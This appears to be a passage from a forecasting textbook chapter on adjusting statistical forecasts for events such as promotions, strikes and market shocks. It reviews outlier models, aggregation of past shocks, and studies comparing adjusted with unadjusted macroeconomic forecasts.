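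The chapter's worked example estimates the effect of the attacks of 11 September 2001 on US air travel, using monthly passenger-miles from January 1996 to May 2005. The fitted effect has a one-off part for September 2001 and a part that is multiplied by 0.814 each month, which gives it a half-life of 3.4 months. By this estimate, traffic was 31 per cent below normal in September 2001, about 20 per cent below in October, 8 per cent below in March 2002 and 2 per cent below in September 2002.

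The decay rate is the least certain part of this estimate. Its standard error is 0.098, and moving the rate by one standard error in either direction gives half-lives of 2.1 and 7.5 months. This estimate uses 45 months of data from the attacks onwards, whereas an analyst at the end of 2001 had only four months.

### Telling a pulse from a lasting change

The air travel model also needed pulses for December 1996, January 1997 and December 2002, for which the chapter gives no cause. Statisticians call such observations *outliers*. Methods that find outliers also sort them by shape, so these methods can help a forecaster collect past effects from a series when nobody recorded the events.

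Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, use four types of outlier. Three are the pulse, which they call an additive outlier, the level shift, and the decaying effect, which they call a temporary change. A temporary change becomes a pulse when d = 0 and a level shift when d = 1. The fourth type, an innovational outlier, is a one-off shock to the noise term that affects later values in the same way as any other shock to the series.

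Each type leaves a different trail of residuals. Take the equation from the previous section, in which half of each period's value carries over to the next, and an effect that starts at 40. Leaving out the noise, the trails are:

| Type | Effect on the series | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 40, −20, 0, 0 |
| Innovational outlier | 40, 20, 10, 5 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| Temporary change, d = 0.7 | 40, 28, 19.6, 13.7 | 40, 8, 5.6, 3.9 |
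| Level shift | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40, 20, 20, 20 |

The procedure tries every outlier type at every date. It estimates the effect size that best fits the residuals, divides that estimate by its standard error, and keeps the type with the largest ratio if that ratio passes a threshold. It then removes the effect and searches again. Later, it re-estimates all the effects together because nearby outliers distort each other's estimates.

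All four trails start with 40, so they can't be told apart in the first period. Chen and Liu show that the four size estimates are identical at the last observation, which makes it "impossible to empirically distinguish the type". A second period helps in some cases. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the second residuals of a pulse and a level shift are four standard deviations apart, but those of a temporary change and a level shift are only 1.2 apart, and it takes several more periods to separate them with any confidence. This second distinction matters most for the total, because a level shift continues after a temporary change would have ended.

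*Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) found that ignoring level shifts or temporary changes makes forecasts considerably less accurate, by an amount that depends partly on how recently the outlier occurred. In a companion paper on forecasting, Chen and Liu (1993) conclude that there may be too little data near the end of a series to identify an outlier's type, which may justify using judgement alongside the model. For example, someone who knows that output fell because of a strike, and that the strike is over, doesn't have to wait for more data to identify the type.

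The catalogue also has a weakness in that its decay rates may be fixed in advance. Chen and Liu recommend setting d to 0.7 when searching for temporary changes. This gives every temporary change a half-life of 1.9 periods and a total effect 3.3 times its first-period effect, regardless of how quickly it actually faded. A forecaster who wants a decay rate for the next event therefore has to estimate it separately.

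### A manufacturer's promotions

Sales promotions are the best-studied repeating event, because companies run so many. In *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*, Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2012) studied a household products manufacturer's weekly forecasts and shipments for 169 SKUs from October 2008 to July 2011. After they dropped records containing zeros, 18,096 cases remained, of which 1,515 (8 per cent) fell in promotion weeks. Software produced a baseline forecast by exponential smoothing, which averages past sales with most weight on recent weeks. The company's forecasters then agreed a final figure with colleagues from sales, marketing and production.

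The baseline was too low in promotion weeks, typically by 30 per cent of actual sales. The managers raised it in 82 per cent of those weeks and ended up 16 per cent too high. Trapero and colleagues measured the size of each adjustment in standard deviations of the product's sales. In promotion weeks, upward adjustments of less than about three standard deviations improved the forecast on average, and larger ones made it worse. Most adjustments were in the smaller range, so a minority of very large ones caused much of the added error.

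Trapero and colleagues then built a model of past promotions, in the same family as Box and Tiao's. It combined exponential smoothing with an effect that began in promotion weeks and could spread over several weeks. The model used data on whether a promotion was running, but not on the discount or the display. They re-estimated it every week and forecast one week ahead. The table shows the MAE of the three forecasts on the test data, again in standard deviations of each product's sales.

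| Test weeks | Baseline forecast | Managers' forecast | Model of past promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a promotion | 0.956 | 1.119 | 0.886 |
| Without a promotion | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.787 |
| All | 0.819 | 0.858 | 0.805 |

In promotion weeks the model's error was 7 per cent lower than the baseline's and 21 per cent lower than the managers'. But for upward adjustments of up to 2.5 standard deviations, the managers could be more accurate than the model. This suggests that they had information the model lacked, and a statistical test also found such information in their forecasts.

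To use that information, Trapero and colleagues built a hybrid forecast, a weighted combination of the managers' and the model's forecasts, with different weights for adjustments inside and outside the range from 0 to 2.5. They estimated the weights on 60 per cent of the promotion cases and tested them on the rest. The hybrid had the lowest error of all the methods, including a 50–50 average of the two forecasts. They seem to have chosen the 2.5 cut-off after looking at results that included the test cases, which would make the hybrid look somewhat more accurate than it is. Trapero and colleagues doubt that managers would keep adjusting in the same way once they knew a formula would reweight their figures.

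The managers did better when an event was over. In weeks without a promotion, their downward adjustments cut the MAE from 0.70 to 0.66. Trapero and colleagues think this is probably because exponential smoothing keeps forecasting high sales for a while after a promotion ends, and the managers knew it had ended.

It is harder to tell how well the managers judged the effects of promotions specifically, because the company recorded which weeks had a promotion but not why anyone changed a forecast. The managers also raised the baseline in 57 per cent of weeks without a promotion, so some of their adjustments in promotion weeks must have had other causes.

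### Two Australian food companies

*Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* uses more detail about each promotion but far less data. It covers one product at each of two large food and drink companies, with 100 weeks of sales at company A and 120 at company B. The companies' own forecasters first list the features of a promotion that they think matter. The analyst keeps those that make a difference in a statistical test, then averages the past rise in sales for each combination of features. At company A, a promotion at about half price with a display at the shop entrance had added 19,816 units a week on average. One at about 30 per cent off, with the product on its normal shelf, had added 4,121. A regression then forecasts sales from the previous two weeks' sales and the type of promotion planned.

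The last 20 weeks at each company served as the test:

| Measure | Company A, adjusted forecast | Company A, model | Company B, adjusted forecast | Company B, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, units | 622 | 329 | 30.9 | 13.6 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 47.1 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 41.7 |

The model roughly halved the MAE but cut the percentage error by only 11 and 14 per cent, probably because a few big promotion weeks dominate the MAE. Company A ran 16 promotions in 100 weeks, so at that rate its test period had about three. With so few, one bad promotion forecast could account for much of the managers' larger error.

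The adjusted forecasts at both companies still looked much better than the unadjusted baselines, whereas the household-goods managers' adjustments made their forecasts worse. The size of the events may explain the difference. Company A sold 9,798 units in an average promotion week and 450 in an ordinary one, so almost any upward adjustment was better than none. The household-goods promotions had small effects compared with the ordinary variation in sales, so adjustments could much more easily overshoot.

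In both comparisons a model did better than unaided adjustment, but the conditions suited a model very well. Companies choose the date and discount of a promotion, similar promotions recur, and the Australian companies normally fixed their plans at least four weeks ahead. *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* acknowledges that its model may not suit new products, which have no sales history. Trapero and colleagues' model had no earlier data on the effect of a product's first promotion, so it had to estimate the effect as the promotion ran. They don't report first promotions separately, so their averages don't show whether managers did better than the model on those. Neither comparison included events such as a first strike or a new kind of tax.

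Newer software can also show the estimated effects to the people who adjust the forecast. In *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, Feddersen and Cleophas (2024) use a neural network that gives weekday, promotion and holiday effects as separate amounts added to an underlying level. A planner who disagrees with the estimated effect of a promotion could change that amount alone, and would be less likely to count the promotion twice. They tested the model's accuracy on retail data but did not test whether planners make better adjustments with it.

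### Events with only a handful of precedents

Many important events have happened a few times before, sometimes to other companies or countries. Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, estimate the effect of each past event, average the estimates and add the average to the baseline forecast. They show that this should reduce the expected squared error whenever V, the variance of the estimated average, is less than μ², where μ is the average effect of events of this kind. The event adds μ² + τ² to the expected squared error without the adjustment and V + τ² with it, where τ² is the variance of the effects from one event to the next.

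This condition is easy to meet when the effects mostly have the same sign. For the firm whose strikes cut output by 10 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, assume that the estimate for each past strike also has a standard error of 4 points. A single past strike then gives V = 16 + 16 = 32, well below μ² = 100, and five strikes give V = 6.4. But τ² remains in the forecast's error variance however many strikes the forecaster collects, because the next strike may differ from the average. In Lin and Eck's simulations, having more past events made it easier to judge whether to adjust, but they found no evidence that it made the forecasts more accurate.

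Lin and Eck's real example is the share price of ConocoPhillips, an oil company, on Monday 9 March 2020. Over the weekend, Russia and the oil exporters' group OPEC had begun a price war, and US states were declaring emergencies over the coronavirus. Lin and Eck used five earlier shocks to the same stock: four from the financial crisis of 2008 and one from an OPEC decision in November 2014. The estimated falls ranged from $0.92 to $7.06. The unadjusted forecast missed Monday's price by $9.87, and subtracting the average estimated fall reduced the miss to $5.32.

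The forecast was still far too high because this was the share's largest shock ever, and an average of past shocks can't exceed the largest of them. Lin and Eck got much closer, within $0.41 to $1.46, by treating the day as two shocks and adding a supply effect from 2014 to a demand effect from 2008. That was reasonable for a day with both kinds of bad news, but they already knew the price when they tried it.

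Lin and Eck recommend checking the method beforehand by treating each past event in turn as the new one. A simple version for ConocoPhillips predicts each of the five effects by averaging the estimates for the other four. The average miss falls from $4.87 with no adjustment to $2.31, with improvements in every case except the $0.92 fall in March 2008. The check is worth doing, but it couldn't have shown that the next shock would be larger than all five.

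### Choosing the comparison class

All of these methods require someone to decide which past events count as similar. An example from *postshock*, a software package for this kind of adjustment, shows how much the forecast depends on that decision (Wang and Eck, 2026). It uses three sets of past events to forecast the volatility of a fund of US financial shares on the day after the 2016 presidential election. The table converts the variances into the typical size of a daily move, in per cent. The baseline forecast was 0.8%, and the fund moved by 4.2%.

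| Past events used | Equal weights | Weighted by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| US elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| US election of 2012, Brexit vote and a Brexit poll release | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| All of these and the Brexit announcement | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Past US elections gave the worst of the three forecasts, even though they are the obvious comparison for a US election. Weighting those elections by similarity made the forecast worse. The weights favoured past events that happened when oil prices, interest rates and expected market volatility were most like those of November 2016. Wang and Eck warn that events with similar measured conditions may not work in the same way. One day's result also doesn't prove that Brexit was the right comparison.

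The average effect across a narrow class of past events is noisy because the class contains few events. Broadening the class reduces the noise but may bring in events whose effects are typically different. Suppose a firm has had three strikes and its industry twenty, and effects vary with a standard deviation of 4 points in both groups. The variance of the average is 16/3 = 5.3 for the firm and 16/20 = 0.8 for the industry. The industry average has the smaller expected squared error if the industry's true mean effect is within about 2.1 points of the firm's, since 2.1² is roughly the difference between the two variances. The forecaster can't observe that gap, and three strikes are too few to estimate it well. Forecasters who work from a list of past cases without a model also have to choose between a narrow and a broad class.

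Past events that help estimate the size of an effect may be the wrong ones for estimating how quickly it fades. The 2008 financial crisis, for instance, might be a fair guide to how far output falls in a pandemic but a poor one to how quickly it recovers. Wang and Eck's package adds the same amount at every horizon, so it gives no decay rate. A forecaster who wants one can fit Box and Tiao's model of a fading effect to each past event and examine the size and decay rate separately.

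## Records of adjusted and unadjusted economic forecasts

In June 2008, a survey of more than 20 banks and institutes found an average forecast of 1.7 per cent for US growth in 2009. The economy shrank by 2.8 per cent. Franses (2021), in *Modeling Judgment in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, uses this error to show that when forecasters publish only their final figures, outside analysts cannot tell whether the models, the adjustments or both were badly wrong. A few researchers have obtained both the unadjusted and adjusted versions of a set of forecasts, and their records are the most direct evidence on whether adjustments improve accuracy.

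### Tracing an error to its source

An early study, *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error* by Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), set out a way to trace forecast errors through the models that produced them. It used quarterly forecasts from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the Office of Business Economics (OBE) in the US Department of Commerce. The researchers had the equations, adjustments and outside assumptions behind each forecast, so they could rerun it with any of these changed.

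They split the error in a forecast variable into five parts: the error in the variable's own equation, the effect of errors elsewhere in the model, whatever the adjustments failed to correct, wrong outside assumptions, and errors carried over from earlier quarters of the same forecast. A cut-down version of their example model shows how this works:

C = a + b(Y − T) + u

I = kY + w

Y = C + I + G

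Here C is consumption, I is investment, Y is national output, and u and w are residuals. The forecaster takes taxes T and government spending G from outside the model, and enters adjustments in place of the unknown u and w. Write Δ for the true value minus the value the forecaster used. Solving the three equations for output gives

error in Y = (Δu + Δw + ΔG − bΔT) / (1 − b − k)

If b is 0.5 and k is 0.1, the model multiplies each error by 2.5, because extra spending becomes income, part of which is spent again. Suppose consumers spend 10 more than the equation implies, and the forecaster enters an adjustment of 6 but guesses government spending 2 too low. The output forecast is then 2.5 × (4 + 2) = 15 too low. The model error alone would have made it 25 too low. The adjustment reduced this by 15, to 10, and the wrong assumption about government spending added 5.

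Haitovsky and colleagues compared two forecasts of the same quarter, one made a year ahead and the other one quarter ahead, to find the part of the error carried over from earlier quarters. Both forecasts used the true inputs and no adjustments. The same residuals apply to both, so any difference comes from the lags in the model.

In a linear model like this one, the parts add up exactly. But large economic models also multiply variables together, so the parts overlap. If a forecaster expects a price of 1.00 and a quantity of 100, and both turn out 10 per cent higher, spending is 121 instead of 100. The price error alone accounts for 10 of the extra 21, and the quantity error alone for another 10. The remaining 1 arises only because both errors happened together, so any rule for assigning it is arbitrary. Haitovsky and colleagues judged such overlaps too small to matter in the two models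 they studied.

The bigger difficulty is that forecasters choose their adjustments and assumptions together. Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues (1972), in *An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models*, give the example of the 10 per cent tax surcharge that took effect in the United States in July 1968. Forecasters working in late 1967 widely assumed that it would apply for the whole of 1968. A researcher can rerun the model with the true date, but the result may not match what the forecasters would have published had they expected the delay, because they might also have adjusted the spending equations differently. Evans and colleagues also describe forecasters who found some figures from a first run of the model implausible and changed the adjustments or the assumptions until the forecast looked reasonable.

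### Two American models in the late 1960s

In *Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, another chapter of the same 1974 book, Haitovsky and colleagues compare three versions of each forecast: one without adjustments, one with adjustments set by a fixed rule from the last two residuals, and one with the adjustments the forecasters actually made. They ran each version once with the forecasters' guessed inputs and once with the true ones. The table shows the MAE, in billions of dollars, for gross national product (GNP), the measure of national output then in use. The Wharton forecasts begin in 1966 and the OBE forecasts in 1967, and both end in the third quarter of 1969.

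| Forecast of nominal GNP | Inputs | No adjustment | Fixed rule | Forecasters' own adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton, one quarter ahead | Guessed | 28.7 | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Wharton, one quarter ahead | True | 27.3 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Wharton, four quarters ahead | Guessed | 27.4 | 23.9 | 12.6 |
| Wharton, four quarters ahead | True | 25.0 | 22.4 | 14.2 |
| OBE, one quarter ahead | Guessed | 6.3 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
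| OBE, one quarter ahead | True | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| OBE, four quarters ahead | Guessed | 24.4 | 22.4 | 19.5 |
| OBE, four quarters ahead | True | 27.4 | 25.6 | 21.4 |

The forecasters' own adjustments gave the smallest error in every row. But for the Wharton forecasts one quarter ahead, about three quarters of the improvement came from the fixed rule, which requires no judgement. Wharton's wage equations had developed large residuals that persisted from quarter to quarter. Without adjustment, these residuals caused an error of about $25 billion in the forecast of household income, and the rule cut that to less than $10 billion. The rule corrected a fault in the model and didn't require the forecaster to know about any event.

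Four quarters ahead, the proportions are reversed, and the forecasters' own judgement accounts for about 75% of Wharton's improvement. They may have known something about the coming year, and they may also have pulled the model's forecasts towards a sensible growth trend, which would have worked well in a period without a recession.

Haitovsky and colleagues were surprised that the published forecasts, which used guessed inputs, were mostly more accurate than the same forecasts with the true inputs. Their explanation is that forecasters had a good idea of where the economy was heading and set the adjustments to produce that result from the inputs they had assumed, so correcting the inputs afterwards made the forecast less accurate. The measured benefit of the adjustments therefore depends on which inputs are used, and no single figure is the correct one. In the OBE forecasts for one quarter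 ahead, replacing the fixed rule with the forecasters' own adjustments reduced the error by $2.6 billion with the guessed inputs but by only $0.2 billion with the true ones.

Haitovsky and colleagues found that Wharton's adjustments to individual consumption equations tended to improve those equations but improved the forecast of total consumption by less. The equations' errors had partly cancelled out, and the adjustments removed some of the offsetting errors.

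The same forecasters also adjusted for events. Haitovsky and colleagues describe how a forecaster would handle a dock strike by lowering the import forecast while it lasted and raising it afterwards as importers cleared the backlog. But their averages combine such adjustments with repairs to equations and allowances for revised data, so they don't show the accuracy of strike adjustments separately. Even with the true inputs and the forecasters' own adjustments, both models were less accurate one quarter ahead than assuming that last quarter's change would repeat, except for the OBE's forecast of real GNP.

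### McNees's four forecasters

Until 1990, a common way to judge adjustments was to compare forecasters who made them with forecasters who didn't. McNees, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, began an article that year with such comparisons. Between 1976 and 1989, four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models had an average RMSE 14 per cent lower than a set of simple, unadjusted time-series equations. For real GNP between 1983 and 1989, however, the same four had an average RMSE 16 per cent higher than the economist Ray Fair's larger model, which he also ran without adjustment. Since these forecasters all used different models, the differences could come from the models as easily as from the adjustments.

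McNees then obtained better data from four unnamed American forecasters, not the same group as before. They gave him both their published forecasts and the mechanical forecasts from the same models. The records covered about three years and 21 variables. Not every forecaster covered every variable, so there were 71 combinations of forecaster and variable. Each combination had 11 to 13 forecasts for one quarter ahead, for a total of 841.

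The adjusted forecast was closer to the outcome in 62 per cent of the 841 cases. It also had the lower RMSE in 54 of the 71 combinations, so a few very large errors did not outweigh the many small gains. McNees got the same overall result with mean absolute errors. He reports how often adjustment lowered the RMSE but not by how much.

The next table covers some of the variables at three horizons, measured in quarters ahead (Q). The first three columns of figures show the percentage of forecasts that adjustment improved. The last three show the number of forecasters whose RMSE it lowered, out of those who forecast the variable. The bottom row counts combinations of forecaster and variable rather than forecasters.

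| Variable | Improved, 1Q | Improved, 4Q | Improved, 8Q | Lower RMSE, 1Q | Lower RMSE, 4Q | Lower RMSE, 8Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90 | 77 | 60 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Long-term interest rates | 78 | 78 | 76 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Consumer prices | 76 | 72 | 61 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Federal deficit | 76 | 71 | 56 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Corporate profits | 74 | 56 | 75 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
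| Exports | 63 | 47 | 30 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Unemployment rate | 60 | 48 | 50 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| GNP price index | 59 | 72 | 85 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Real GNP | 55 | 50 | 50 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Change in business inventories | 46 | 40 | 48 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Imports | 36 | 28 | 44 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| All 21 variables | 62 | 57 | 58 | 54/71 | 48/71 | 45/71 |

Adjustment helped most with interest rates and consumer prices. It helped little with real GNP, and beyond the first quarter three of the four forecasters would have had a lower RMSE for real GNP without it. All four would have forecast imports more accurately without adjustment at every horizon.

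On average, adjustments helped less at longer horizons, but only because of two of the forecasters. Forecaster 1's adjustments improved 68 per cent of the one-quarter forecasts and 33 per cent of the eight-quarter ones, and forecaster 3's share fell from 62 to 53 per cent. Forecaster 2's share stayed about level (66 and 65 per cent), and forecaster 4's rose from 55 to 64 per cent. McNees suggests that some forecasters care more about the next quarter because their clients trade financial assets, while others serve clients who plan further ahead.

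McNees is too confident when he treats the 62 per cent as statistically secure because of the number of forecasts. The 841 forecasts cover only about a dozen quarters, and a surprise in one quarter affects output, consumption, profits and imports at once, so they contain much less evidence than 841 unrelated forecasts would. The results further ahead are weaker still, since each combination had only four to six forecasts for eight quarters ahead and the periods overlapped. He ran no significance tests on these longer-range results.

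### How far each adjustment went

McNees also measured whether the forecasters adjusted by the right amount. He divided each adjustment by the error it should have corrected:

J = (published forecast − mechanical forecast) / (outcome − mechanical forecast)

It follows that

error of published forecast = (1 − J) × error of mechanical forecast

A J of 1 means a perfect forecast. Adjustment reduces the size of the error only if 1 − J lies between −1 and 1, so J must lie between 0 and 2. Suppose the mechanical forecast for growth is 2.0 per cent and growth turns out at 3.0 per cent, an error of 1.0 percentage point. For this case, the table gives a published forecast in each range of J, with the share of McNees's 841 one-quarter forecasts in that range.

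| J | Published forecast | J in this example | Error | Result | Share of forecasts, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Wrong direction, less accurate | 26 |
| 0 to 1 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Too small, more accurate | 46 |
| 1 to 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Too large, still more accurate | 17 |
| Above 2 | 4.4 | 2.4 | −1.4 | Too large, less accurate | 11 |

The two helpful groups add up to 63 per cent instead of 62, probably because of rounding.

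McNees concludes that forecasters were more often "too aggressive" than "too timid", by 54 per cent to 46, but he counts every adjustment in the wrong direction as too aggressive, because a smaller one would have done less damage. Among the adjustments that went in the right direction, 46 out of 74 were too small, so these forecasters did not usually exaggerate an effect that they had correctly foreseen. Adjustments that made a forecast worse usually went in the wrong direction (26 per cent of all the forecasts) and less often went much too far in the right one (11 per cent).

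J also doesn't measure the size of the errors. If the mechanical forecast is only 0.05 points too low and the forecaster adds 0.2, J is 4, but the error grows by only 0.1. Some of the 11 per cent of harmfully large adjustments may have added only a little error to forecasts that were already nearly right.

### The best weights

To take size into account, McNees calculated the fixed weight W that each forecaster should have put on the adjustments to a given variable. It minimises the sum of the squared values of

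mechanical forecast + W × adjustment − outcome

Each weight is the coefficient from regressing the mechanical forecast's error on the adjustment. A weight of 1 means that the forecaster could not have done better by scaling all the adjustments up or down.

Suppose a forecaster adds 2 to a mechanical forecast on two occasions. The first forecast was 3 too low, so the adjustment was too small. The second was 1 too high, so the adjustment was in the wrong direction. The best weight on the adjustments, meaning the one that minimizes the sum of squared errors, is (2 × 3 + 2 × (−1)) / (2² + 2²) = 0.5. Halving both adjustments leaves errors of 2 and −2, whose squares add to 8, compared with 10 for either the full adjustments or none. The best weight is below 1 even though the adjustment in the right direction should have been larger. A forecaster who can't tell in advance which adjustments will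 go wrong has to shrink them all, as the theory of noisy adjustments implies.

A clear majority of McNees's weights were below 1, although many were close to it. He counted those that differed from 1 at a 50 per cent confidence level, a very lenient test:

| Horizon | Weights below 1 | Weights above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 32 | 13 |
| Four quarters | 34 | 14 |
| Eight quarters | 33 | 17 |

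He adds that weights below 1 predominate even more strongly under a stricter test, at the 90 per cent level. Forecaster 4 was an exception, with more weights above 1 than below it at four quarters (9 to 6) and at eight quarters (8 to 5), and so should often have adjusted by more. Forecasters also tended to adjust their one-quarter-ahead forecasts of corporate profits and the federal deficit too little.

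McNees fitted each of these weights to at most 13 forecasts whose outcomes he already knew, and did not test whether the weights would have improved the following year's forecasts. His results support shrinking adjustments in general but are a poor guide to how much a particular forecaster should shrink them.

### Fresh data or knowledge of events

The four groups produced McNees's mechanical forecasts with a fixed rule for carrying forward recent residuals, so the baseline already includes part of the correction. This makes it harder for the forecasters' own adjustments to show an improvement. In the Wharton forecasts of the 1960s, a rule of this kind produced most of the improvement one quarter ahead, and McNees's figures would leave out such a gain. The figures come closer to measuring what people added by judgement, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to let a forecaster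 override an automatic correction.

But much of what the forecasters added may have been recent data. Quarterly models use figures for complete quarters, while the people running them can also see more recent news. Haitovsky and colleagues describe a Wharton forecaster working halfway through a quarter. The model predicts unemployment of 7 per cent, but the first month's figure is 6 per cent. The forecaster might then subtract 0.8 points from the unemployment equation so that the whole model predicts about 6.1 per cent. This adjustment will usually improve the forecast, but it requires no insight into any event, and an automatic method that used monthly data could do the same.

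McNees thought that the availability of current data explained much of his own table. Forecasters can look up interest rates on any day of the quarter, and adjustment improved 90 per cent of their forecasts of short-term rates one quarter ahead but only 60 per cent at eight quarters. Adjustment made forecasts of imports and inventories less accurate, and few reliable current figures for these were available even when the first GNP estimate came out. The explanation doesn't fit every variable. Adjustment improved 74 per cent of forecasts of corporate profits, which are published after a long delay, but only 56 per cent of forecasts of the money stock, which is published weekly.

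A forecaster who adjusts for a tax rise due in a year should improve accuracy most at the four-quarter horizon and very little before then. Adjustment did help a few variables more at longer horizons, most clearly the GNP price index, for which the figure rose from 59 to 85 per cent. McNees attributes this to forecasters' ability to keep the model's long-run inflation forecasts from drifting, which again is a correction to the model and not a use of knowledge about a coming event.

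He argues that events are a good reason to adjust, and lists droughts, freezes, strikes, oil shocks and price controls as events whose economic effects standard models capture badly. But the four forecasters did not give him their reasons for each change, so 62 per cent is not the success rate for adjustments about strikes or taxes. That rate could be higher, because the forecaster has information that the model lacks, or lower, because an estimate of a rare event's effect is much less precise than last month's unemployment figure.

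### British forecasts in the 1980s

Britain's Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau, funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, kept an unusually good archive of forecasts from the main British groups, together with all their assumptions and adjustments. Wallis and Whitley (1991), in *Sources of error in forecasts and expectations*, used the archive to separate the contributions of forecaster and model for four groups that published forecasts between 1984 and 1988.

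Wallis and Whitley found that adjustments substantially improved the forecasts. The published forecasts, which included adjustments but relied on guesses about outside conditions, were usually more accurate than forecasts from the same models run without adjustments but with the true inputs. Wallis and Whitley take this partly as a sign that the models were misspecified. They also report that a good part of the gain came from adjustments that made the forecast start from the actual state of the economy. A fixed rule could have made some of those corrections too.

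Turner (1990), in *The role of judgement in macroeconomic forecasting*, examined one forecast each from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research and the London Business School. Only a few adjustments had a major effect, and these helped to explain why the two forecasts disagreed. Turner concluded that forecasters could reasonably be asked to explain their judgements, because an account of the few that matter would be short. Donihue (1993), in *Evaluating the role judgment plays in forecast accuracy*, uses a similar record from the University of Michigan's quarterly model of the US economy and observes that published forecasts largely reflect the forecaster's judgement.

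Clements (1995), in *Rationality and the Role of Judgement in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, likewise found that adjustments tend to improve accuracy. The adjustments also seemed to make forecasts steadier from one round to the next than the model's would have been. In 1999 Fildes and Stekler wrote that the evidence "unequivocally favors such interventions". That is fair for short-term forecasts overall, but too strong for McNees's forecasts of imports, or of real GNP a year or two ahead. None of these studies measured the accuracy of adjustments for one-off events separately.

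### Later comparisons

Forecasters might have less to correct in newer models than in those of the 1980s. The closest modern equivalent to McNees's data comes from a 2011 study of forecasts by the CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau. Franses, who co-authored the study, reports that the bureau's model had more than 1,000 equations and that its experts had adjusted every one of the model's forecasts. The final forecasts were generally more accurate than the model's. The bureau had not kept the unadjusted figures, so the researchers recreated them by rerunning old versions of the model. They did not know the exact reasons for the adjustments.

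The Bank of England study *Evaluating UK Point and Density Forecasts from an Estimated DSGE Model* (Fawcett, Waldron and colleagues, 2015) compared the Bank's main economic model, COMPASS, with a set of statistical models and with the published forecasts of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. To make the comparison fair, Fawcett and colleagues re-estimated the models for every quarter from 2000 to early 2013, using only the data available at the time. All the forecasts deteriorated badly after the financial crisis began, though COMPASS did relatively better at longer horizons. *How did the Bank's forecasts perform before, during and after the crisis?* (2015), a summary on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, reports that expert judgement and other outside information can improve model forecasts, especially up to a year ahead.

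McNees found much the same pattern for American forecasters as a group, with the same ambiguity. The committee had a wider range of information than the model, including recent data, so its advantage in forecasting the next few quarters may have little to do with insight about events. The comparison is also looser than the Dutch one, because the committee's forecasts were not simply adjusted versions of the COMPASS forecasts in the study.

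Other researchers have tried to work out adjustments from published forecasts alone. Franses and Welz (2020), in *Does More Expert Adjustment Associate with Less Accurate Professional Forecasts?*, studied forecasters who update their forecast for a given year every month. They assumed that each forecaster runs a model only once a year, so that every change in between is a change in the adjustment. They also assumed that each month's adjustment equals a share ρ of the previous month's plus a random shock. The correlation between one monthly change and the next is then (ρ − 1)/2, so a correlation of −0.2 implies that 60 per cent of the adjustment carries over. They used this correlation and the variance of the monthly changes to estimate the variance of the shocks for each year.

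Forecasters made larger errors in years when their estimated shocks were more variable. For US data from 1996 to 2018, the relationship was statistically significant for 9 of 11 forecasters of GDP growth, 10 of 11 for inflation and 7 of 11 for unemployment. In other countries it held in 79 per cent of cases for growth but only 20 per cent for unemployment.

This result does not show that adjusting causes errors. In a year like 2008, forecasters change their figures a lot as news arrives and still end up far from the outcome, but they might have missed by even more without adjusting. The assumption about models is also doubtful, since many forecasters can rerun a model whenever new data come out, and Franses and Welz would then count the model's revisions as judgement. They acknowledge that the method depends on its assumptions and that data revisions may explain part of the result for GDP.

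Bernardi (2017), in *Benchmarking Judgmentally Adjusted Forecasts (Digest Summary)*, describes another indirect study, which inferred the experts' contribution to International Monetary Fund forecasts for the United States and the Netherlands by comparing the forecasts with two benchmarks. Adjustment helped in about one of every four quarters, mostly during recoveries such as late 2009 and the middle of 2012. This is far below McNees's 62 per cent, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the researchers constructed the benchmarks themselves instead of using the forecasters' own models, and the sample was small.

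Franses proposes to address the problem of missing records by making the judgement itself reproducible. The baseline forecast comes from a simple equation based on past growth. The forecaster adds a correction, calculated from a large set of other variables, only when it passes a threshold that the forecaster has set beforehand and reports for each forecast. He illustrates this with forecasts of growth in 52 African countries, where the correction for each country depends on growth in the others and applies only if it is more than 1.5 standard deviations from zero. Anyone could check afterwards whether the corrections had helped. However, the method can't handle an announced strike or a new tax, because those don't show up in the other variables until they start to have an effect.

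### Judgement in probability forecasts

All these records are of single-figure forecasts. Many central banks also publish a *density forecast*, which gives a probability for each range of outcomes, and knowledge of an event may change more than the centre of that distribution. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a strike that would lower growth by 2 points. The average forecast falls by 0.5 points, the variance rises by 0.25 × 0.75 × 2² = 0.75, and the distribution gets a longer tail on the low side. A forecaster who only subtracts 0.5 points describes an unlikely outcome, since growth will either be 2 points lower because of the strike or be unaffected.

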